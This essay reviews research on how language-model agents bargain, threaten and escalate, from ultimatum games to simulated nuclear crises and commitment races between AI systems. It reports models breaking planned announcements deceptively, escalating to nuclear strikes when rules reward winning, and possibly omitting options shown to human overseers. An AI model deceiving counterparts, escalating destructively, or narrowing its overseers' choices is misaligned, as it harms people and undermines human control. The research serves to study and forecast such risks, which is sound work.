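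There is some evidence that language models have picked up a similar tendency to refuse. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarises several studies in which models rejected low offers unless they were told to act as purely rational maximisers. How closely they matched people depended on the model and the prompt. In Affonso's experiments, Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% of the money as proposers, close to the human average of 40%. Inferring human-like refusals from these offers would be risky, because the link between what people offer and what they refuse might not hold for models.

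The tendency to refuse can also fade during a game. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), 300 pairs of language-model agents with profiles based on survey respondents played ten rounds of the ultimatum game. The average offer fell from 40.0 in the first round to 26.9 in the last. Responders' rejection rate rose to a peak of 19.0% in round seven. It then fell to about 2% by the end despite the lower offers, a change that a test with a single offer would have missed.

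Models may respond like people partly because they are familiar with the ultimatum game. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) put models in conditions meant to induce sadness or disgust, emotions that make people reject more unfair offers. Most of the models also rejected more. The paper suggests that this may be because the game and these effects are well represented in training data. If so, the same model might respond quite differently to an insulting offer for a lamp in a conversation that doesn't resemble a famous experiment.

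*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested four models in several economic games, including the ultimatum game. Asking for a multiple-choice answer instead of an open-ended one significantly changed the models' choices in about half of the games. A single figure for the lowest offer a model will accept is therefore hard to interpret unless it stays about the same across different wordings and formats.

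### How they respond to threats

Human writing also has gaps. For *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the person a language model represents. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys an advertisement. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

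In preliminary tests, some models seemed never to give in to threats. Others gave in even to pointless threats, where the victim had no reason to prevent the threatened act, and even strong models often did this as frequently as they gave in to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that the models' training text contains very few pointless threats. When someone in a story threatens to do something odd, the victim usually has a reason to prevent it, so giving in is a plausible continuation. The models tested, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old, and newer ones may not make this mistake. The example still shows how a model can respond sensibly to familiar threats but badly to kinds that are rare in its training text.

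A model's willingness to carry out its threats can also depend on circumstances that an ordinary test would miss. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both players announced an intention and chose an action, and the two did not have to match. Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the side with more territory after 12 to 20 turns won.

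GPT-5.2 seemed restrained in games without a deadline, using tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of them and winning none. With a deadline, it used these weapons in every game and won 75%. Its average action rose from 78 to 200 on Payne's escalation scale, where a tactical nuclear strike is 450 and all-out nuclear war is 1,000. The games with deadlines also involved different crises, so the deadline may not be the only cause. But the other two models' averages hardly changed (from 187 to 198 for Claude and from 183 to 180 for Gemini), so the new crises did not simply make every model more aggressive.

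Payne concludes that GPT-5.2's safety training gave it a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute prohibition. Anyone who saw only the games without deadlines could easily have mistaken the threshold for a prohibition.

The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27%). This doesn't show how well threats worked, since opponents sometimes de-escalate without one. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats but often didn't carry them out, and its opponents began to discount them. Claude made 34 and acted on its warnings more consistently. But it also threatened a strategic nuclear attack on cities ten times and never launched one, so it is unclear whether it would have if an opponent had defied the threat.

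Two agents that always cooperate also never find out how the other would respond to betrayal. Affonso measured this response by having models play repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, with partners that sometimes defected. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%).

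Another hidden difference appeared in the last round, when nobody could retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds but never in the tenth, when Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time. These newer models played each game only once with each type of partner, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap in the last round is too large to dismiss.

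### Announcements as commitments

An agent can also commit itself by announcing what it will do. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether three leading models kept to such announcements in six repeated games. In each of ten rounds, a model made a private plan, announced an action to the other players and then acted. The private plans let the researchers distinguish planned deception from a change of mind. In the conditions with the most deception, when models broke an announcement, they had already planned to do so more than 90% of the time.

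The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another, so keeping promises in one situation is weak evidence that a model will keep them in the next. Some models treated announcements as binding and others did not. When they played together, their payoffs differed from the first round, and the gap lasted through all ten. The models that took announcements literally did not learn to overcome this problem during the game.

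### Searching for rare failures

Developers can look for rare situations instead of waiting for them to occur. In adversarial training, a person or another AI system searches for inputs that make an agent behave badly, and the developers then train the agent on those inputs. In his 2020 agenda, Clifton asked whether adversarial training would by default reveal a propensity to make destructive threats, or whether finding it would take specialised techniques.

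What the search finds probably depends on what it rewards. A self-interested attacker, like the one that learned to lie to a frozen partner in Piche and colleagues' study, is good at profiting from an agent's mistakes but gains little from finding situations in which both sides lose. Against a responder that rejects offers below 30, it would learn to offer 30 and keep 70, which avoids the refusals that the developers need to examine.

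An attacker rewarded for reducing the two sides' combined payoff would instead keep making low offers, because each rejection destroys the full 100. To find destructive threats, the reward would also have to count cases in which the agent under test carries out a threat. This search is harder in long negotiations because the attacker may need a series of moves to bring about the right situation. Payne's experiment was a small manual search of this kind, and it found a large change in GPT-5.2's behaviour even though it covered only a few types of crisis.

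Once developers find a gap in training, they can train on it directly. Oesterheld and colleagues wanted a model to respond to a threat to burn the threatener's own money exactly as it would to a threat of real harm, so that threateners would choose the harmless threat and nobody would suffer if they carried it out. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 69 of their scenarios and tested it on the other 32, where it responded to the two kinds of threat in closely matching ways.

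As a side effect, the training also changed the fine-tuned model's probability of acting to prevent money from burning when nobody had made a threat, by roughly 9 percentage points. A second method avoided most of this side effect without retraining the model's decisions. It used separate prompts to detect a money-burning threat, rewrite it as an ordinary one and respond to the rewritten version. On models that could do the rewriting reliably, this method made responses to the two kinds of threat match almost as well as fine-tuning did, and it changed behaviour in the other situations by at most 1 to 5 points.

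## Predicting conflict between AI systems from how they bargain

If a lamp sale falls through, the maker and the customer only miss out on the gains from the deal, but two states that fail to agree may go to war and both end up far worse off than before. Clifton and others at the Center on Long-Term Risk fear that powerful AI systems, or people relying on them, could fail in the same way. Whether bargaining experiments can help predict such failures depends partly on what causes the failures.

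### Why parties fight when both would prefer a deal

Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and the war costs each side 20. A can expect 60 − 20 = 40 from fighting, and B can expect 40 − 20 = 20. Any peaceful division that gives A between 40 and 80 is better for both than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions, and asked what could stop rational leaders from reaching one. Clifton lists three explanations from Fearon's article: private information, the lack of a credible commitment, and indivisible stakes.

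Private information can eliminate the range of acceptable settlements. Suppose A has a secret weapon and puts its chance of winning at 80%, while B doesn't know about the weapon and puts its own chance at 70%. A now expects 60 from a war and B expects 50, and no division of 100 gives both that much. A could tell B about the weapon, but a country without one would have reason to make the same claim, so B may not believe it.

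In other cases both sides know everything relevant, but one cannot commit to keeping its promises. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 60% to 90% next year. B could then expect 10 − 20 = −10 from a war and would give up the whole territory to avoid one. A may offer B 30 today in return for peace, but will have no reason to honour the offer next year, so B does better by fighting now, for an expected 20.

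The third explanation applies when the parties can't divide what they want. Clifton describes a workaround from the political scientist Robert Powell. If both sides trust a simulator of the war, they can let a simulated war decide who gets the territory. A then expects 60 and B expects 40, and each keeps the 20 it would have lost by fighting. But the loser of the simulated war gets nothing and could still expect something from a real one, so the plan works only if both sides can commit to accepting the result. Powell (2006) argued that in cases like this, indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem, and Fearon also counted "essentially just two mechanisms".

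A disposition learned in training could ease these problems or make them worse. Liu and colleagues' buyer learned to say falsely that it could pay no more, which was profitable in sales. A system known for this habit would struggle to convince an opponent that it really would fight. The greedy agents that Piche and colleagues trained told each other the truth about their hands, which would help with private information. Doing what one has announced would help with commitment, although Shi and colleagues found models that did so in one game and not in another. When the stakes are indivisible, avoiding conflict depends on whether an agent will accept a lottery and honour the result after losing.

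An overview of research by the Center on Long-Term Risk adds other causes. An agent may punish a betrayal that never happened. The Soviet Union might have done this if the officer Stanislav Petrov had believed a false report of a missile launch. Two agents may make commitments that cannot both be met. Or an agent may not want an agreement, and may even want to harm the other side. The overview suggests that some kinds of training could produce a desire to harm, as human evolution may have done, because hurting a rival can improve one's relative position. Only this last cause points to a flaw in an AI system's goals. The others could lead to conflict even between systems that faithfully serve the people or organisations they act for.

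### When two demands don't fit together

In a research agenda on reducing the harm from conflict, the Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example of incompatible commitments. Two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, but each takes time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before learning that the other has too. They could instead promise to back down if their demands clashed, but an opponent that knew this could safely demand more.

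This gives each side a reason to commit first. In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, unless the other has just done the same. Clifton points out that transparency could make such races safer or more dangerous. A country that monitors its rival may discover a doomsday device before the rival finishes it, but transparency also gives each side more reason to make such commitments, because the other side can see them.

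Suppose two agents must divide 100, and each locks in a demand of 60 with probability 0.3 and otherwise demands 40. They clash only if both demand 60. If they choose independently, this happens in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of negotiations. If their choices always match, it happens in 30%. If a shared signal ensures that at most one of them demands 60, it never happens. Now suppose that high stakes raise the probability of demanding 60 to 0.6. The clash rates become:

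| Relation between the agents' choices | Each demands 60 with probability 0.3 | Each demands 60 with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| They avoid clashing as far as possible | 0% | 20% |
| They choose independently | 9% | 36% |
| Their choices always match | 30% | 60% |

A test that measured each agent's demands perfectly at low stakes would be little help in predicting the danger at high stakes. A forecaster also needs to know how often the agents make the larger demand when the stakes are high, and whether they tend to make it at the same time. The consequences of a clash matter too, since they could range from a lost sale to a war.

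How often two copies of one model clash depends on whether demands vary between models or within each model, since copies don't always make the same demand. If 30% of models always demand 60 and the others never do, two copies of a randomly chosen model clash 30% of the time. If every model instead has a 30% chance of demanding 60 in each negotiation, and copies choose independently, they clash 9% of the time.

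*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) provides the closest evidence. In each round, two agents running on the same model chose whether to attack or do nothing. The best outcome for an agent was attacking alone, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacked. Any attack ended the game, which otherwise stopped after ten rounds, a limit the agents didn't know about. Chupilkin ran 20 games with each of four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini). Of the 80 games, 52 (65%) ended in war, all but one of them in the first round.

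Sonnet never attacked. In the other 60 games, both copies attacked in 27, one attacked in 25 and neither did in 8. In these games, the copies attacked about 66% of the time. If each had chosen independently at that rate, we would expect about 26, 27 and 7. They shared a tendency to attack, but otherwise seem to have matched no more often than chance. Copies that received identical prompts and chose without randomness would always act the same way.

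Adding a third agent raised the proportion of games that ended in war to 81.3%. The results for the three belligerent models are close to what the extra agent alone would produce. If three agents each independently attack 66% of the time, the chance of peace is only 4%, and these models kept the peace in one game out of 60. Sonnet's behaviour did change, from no wars to six wars in 20 games.

A forecaster with accurate probabilities still cannot know which particular negotiation will fail. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin came up heads. This does not rule out estimating how often a given pair of agents will clash, or which pairs are more dangerous.

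### What simulated crises have found

Crisis simulations resemble destructive conflict more than price negotiations do, but their rules strongly influence the results. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changed the board game Diplomacy so that players could gain from peace. Each year, a player earned a point for every supply centre it controlled and lost one for every military unit it kept. Seven copies of GPT-4 or Claude 2 achieved better joint results than players that moved at random, but many other models did not.

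The peace was fragile. Mukobi and colleagues found that it took only one player to exploit the rest by cooperating until they had largely disarmed, then switching to a policy trained for conquest. The language models often failed to defend themselves and kept attributing peaceful motives to the attacker long after its attacks had begun. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it used old models and only five games per condition. Mukobi and colleagues also said it was unclear how well findings from Diplomacy would carry over to the real world.

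The models in Payne's Project Kahn simulation look far more warlike. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games. No model ever chose any of the eight conciliatory actions available, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender.

Payne's rules rewarded escalation, however. On each turn, the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. One side's gain was the other's loss, so in terms of territory there was no settlement that both would prefer. The games show that these models will escalate when the rules reward it. They are much weaker evidence that the models would fail to reach a bargain that benefits both sides, which is the failure Fearon set out to explain.

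Payne also had each model play one game against a copy of itself. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and finished the game by the seventh, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for the full 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. One game per pair proves little, but it illustrates how copies could reinforce a shared tendency towards aggression or restraint.

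Two newer studies gave models single decisions instead of whole games. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, had eight models advise real states in 151 invented situations and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 situations about escalation, the options were to do nothing further, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, put nine models in the last round of a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons and launching a strike guaranteed victory without retaliation. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians or ethics in the prompt.

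GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the recent studies, and its use of nuclear weapons varied enormously:

| Setting | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues: advice in a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne: games without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne: games with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent: final move with no possible retaliation, in English | 100% of runs |

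The first two rows may be compatible, since a 2% chance per turn would lead to at least one use in about a third of 20-turn games. The rates in the last two rows are too high for this to explain. A model that seems to follow a taboo when giving advice may ignore it when a strike is the obvious way to win.

Simulations cannot show how often such circumstances will arise, or what a model would do if it believed lives were at stake. Touchent presented the decision as a board game partly because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. A model that launches in a game might therefore refuse in a real crisis, or it might launch if somebody described the real crisis as a game.

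### From a bargaining test to a forecast

To predict conflict from tests like these, a forecaster has to accept four premises:

- The deployed system resembles the tested one.
- Its disposition survives higher stakes.
- Its principals do not override it.
- The test includes the moves that cause conflict.

There is some evidence that each developer's models keep a recognisable style of play. Payne reports "striking parallels" with an earlier tournament covering nearly 32,000 decisions in the prisoner's dilemma, in which Google's model was ruthless, OpenAI's models cooperated and Anthropic's was flexible. But the developers' ranking can reverse between studies. In Chupilkin's games, GPT-5 was the most belligerent model, with war in 96.3% of its games across all conditions, and Sonnet was the least, at 32.5%. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and Claude won every game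 by escalating. Both the model versions and the rules differed, so we can't tell which caused the reversal. Either would be a problem for a forecaster, because developers often replace their models.

Even the same version of a model can behave differently in another language. Touchent found that when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already certain to win without a strike, it launched one in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese runs. With the prompt still in English, it launched in 37% of runs when told to reason in Japanese and in 93% when told to reason in English. Five of the nine models showed no such effect, and most of those five launched in nearly every run in any language.

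A model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Jensen and colleagues gave each model every prompt five times, with the options in random order. The models gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. A developer who tested each prompt only once would have missed this variation.

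The evidence on higher stakes is mixed. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. This clearly increased the choice of nuclear threats or use in only three of the eight models, by 8.3 percentage points at most. The prospect of defeat had a much larger effect in other experiments. In Touchent's English runs, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when it was level or ahead, but it launched in 90% of runs where a strike was its only way to avoid losing. This resembles the effect of deadlines on GPT-5.2. The trained buyers and sellers discussed earlier never faced a comparable threat of defeat.

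Principals may prevent a dangerous disposition from doing harm. If each side's overseers independently reversed half of its demands for 60 in the earlier example, the probability of making such a demand would fall from 0.6 to 0.3 and the clash rate from 36% to 9%. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Jensen and colleagues also warn that AI systems may still shape the assessments and options that those humans see. Overseers have little protection against a system that omits an option from the list it gives them.

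States may also have a reason to give up control. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. If so, being able to override an AI system weakens its principals' bargaining position, and they could give up that ability for the same reason a driver in a game of chicken throws away the steering wheel.

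The premise about moves fails most clearly for price negotiations, where the worst either side can do is refuse to trade. Crisis simulations add threats and violence but leave out many peaceful moves. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" added, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. In all 14, they proposed conditional cooperation, which the original options had not allowed.

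Restraint in one kind of decision is also a poor predictor of restraint in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios and never chose to use nuclear weapons, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

None of these simulations let an agent bind itself irrevocably. The agents in Payne's and Chupilkin's games could announce what they would do, but were always free to act differently. We therefore have no direct evidence of how often current models would lock in incompatible demands if they could.

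### Will more capable systems reason their way out?

Conflict wastes resources that both sides could have shared, so a sufficiently capable system has a strong reason to avoid it. In the earlier example, if a clash leaves each side with 0, demanding 60 yields more on average than demanding 40 only if the opponent demands 60 less than a third of the time. If each side instead loses 140 in a clash, that threshold falls to 10%. Two agents that independently demand 60 at these break-even rates would clash 11% of the time in the first case and 1% in the second. Higher stakes can therefore make rational agents more careful, the opposite of the rise from 0.3 to 0.6 assumed earlier.

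The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts in its overview that very intelligent agents will often find ways to cooperate, and that people with capable, trustworthy AI assistants will be better placed than we are to prevent conflict. On this view, habits learned in today's bargaining games hardly matter, because later systems will recognise the harmful ones and drop them.

Chupilkin's experiment shows a limit to this argument. In one condition, the agents knew the game would last exactly ten rounds, and some reasoned backwards from the end. In the last round there is no future peace to protect, so attacking is advantageous. Each side should therefore expect an attack in the tenth round, which removes the reason for restraint in the ninth, and so on back to the first. All 80 games ended in war, including every game played by Sonnet, which had kept the peace when it didn't know the length. Sixty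 of the wars began in the first round. In 52 of the 80, both agents attacked, an outcome each ranked below mutual peace.

A cleverer model would not necessarily reason differently, because the agents had no way to commit to restraint and thinking more carefully did not give them one. Different rules might give them one. When Chupilkin let agents send public, non-binding messages, the proportion of games ending in war fell from 65% to 42.5%. Most of this drop came in the first round, where wars fell from 51 to 33, even though agents could not read any messages until the second round. The prospect of communicating seems to have been enough to make some agents wait.

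The overview also gives reasons why early behaviour might persist. The first powerful systems may have harmful goals, and then nobody will be able to rely on them to design better successors. If they do serve their principals, they will still face a bargaining problem over what the successors should be like. Fast-moving competition may also leave little time to reconsider.

These arguments apply more strongly to commitments than to habits. A capable agent can abandon a habit, such as opening with a very low offer, once it finds that the habit leads to worse outcomes. A commitment is supposed to survive that kind of reconsideration. If an early system has bound its successor to demand 60%, the successor may be unable to withdraw that demand even if it predicts that the demand will lead to disaster.

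### Making a clash less costly

One response is to accept that demands may clash and try to make the result less destructive. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. They could keep these demands but agree that, if the demands clash, both will try to take control without using doomsday devices. A simulated war like Powell's could serve the same purpose.

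Neither side has to accept the other's idea of a fair share, which avoids the obstacle that stopped agents with clashing conventions. The two sides also don't have to lower their demands, so joining need not weaken their bargaining positions.

Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. An agent adopts an additional goal, such as preventing someone from pressing a harmless button, and responds to threats against it as it would to threats against what it really cares about. Threateners can then make the harmless threat instead without losing anything. Oesterheld and colleagues intended threats to burn money to work this way.

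Such an arrangement can backfire if it leads the agents to make larger demands. Suppose each side loses 100 in a clash and clashes happen 9% of the time, for an average loss of 9. Replacing clashes with contests in which each side loses 30 would reduce the average loss to 2.7. But if the agents then demand more because they have less to lose, and contests happen 36% of the time, the average loss rises to 10.8, which is higher than the original 9.

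The agenda therefore looks for conditions under which agents would not raise their demands. One candidate is that an agent must demand exactly what it would have demanded if its opponent had refused to take part, but the opponent may have trouble verifying this. The agents might also prefer different safe Pareto improvements and insist on their own, which would recreate the original bargaining problem. The agenda cites a 2024 proof by DiGiovanni and colleagues that agents would each choose to take part under certain assumptions, including some about what they believe of opponents that refuse. It lists several of these assumptions as questions for further research.

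The center expects advanced AI systems to use such methods by default but worries that someone might rule them out too early. For example, developers might, as a precaution, forbid a system from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal.

To find such problems early, the center plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. It intends to start with simple conversations and move towards negotiations in settings such as Welfare Diplomacy and Project Kahn. It has found that current models mostly reason poorly about these improvements, even with a lot of explanation. But it expects clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and says it is unclear how well evidence from current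 AI systems will transfer to future ones. If it learns little from the tests, it plans to concentrate on theory and on preparing AI systems to help with the research.
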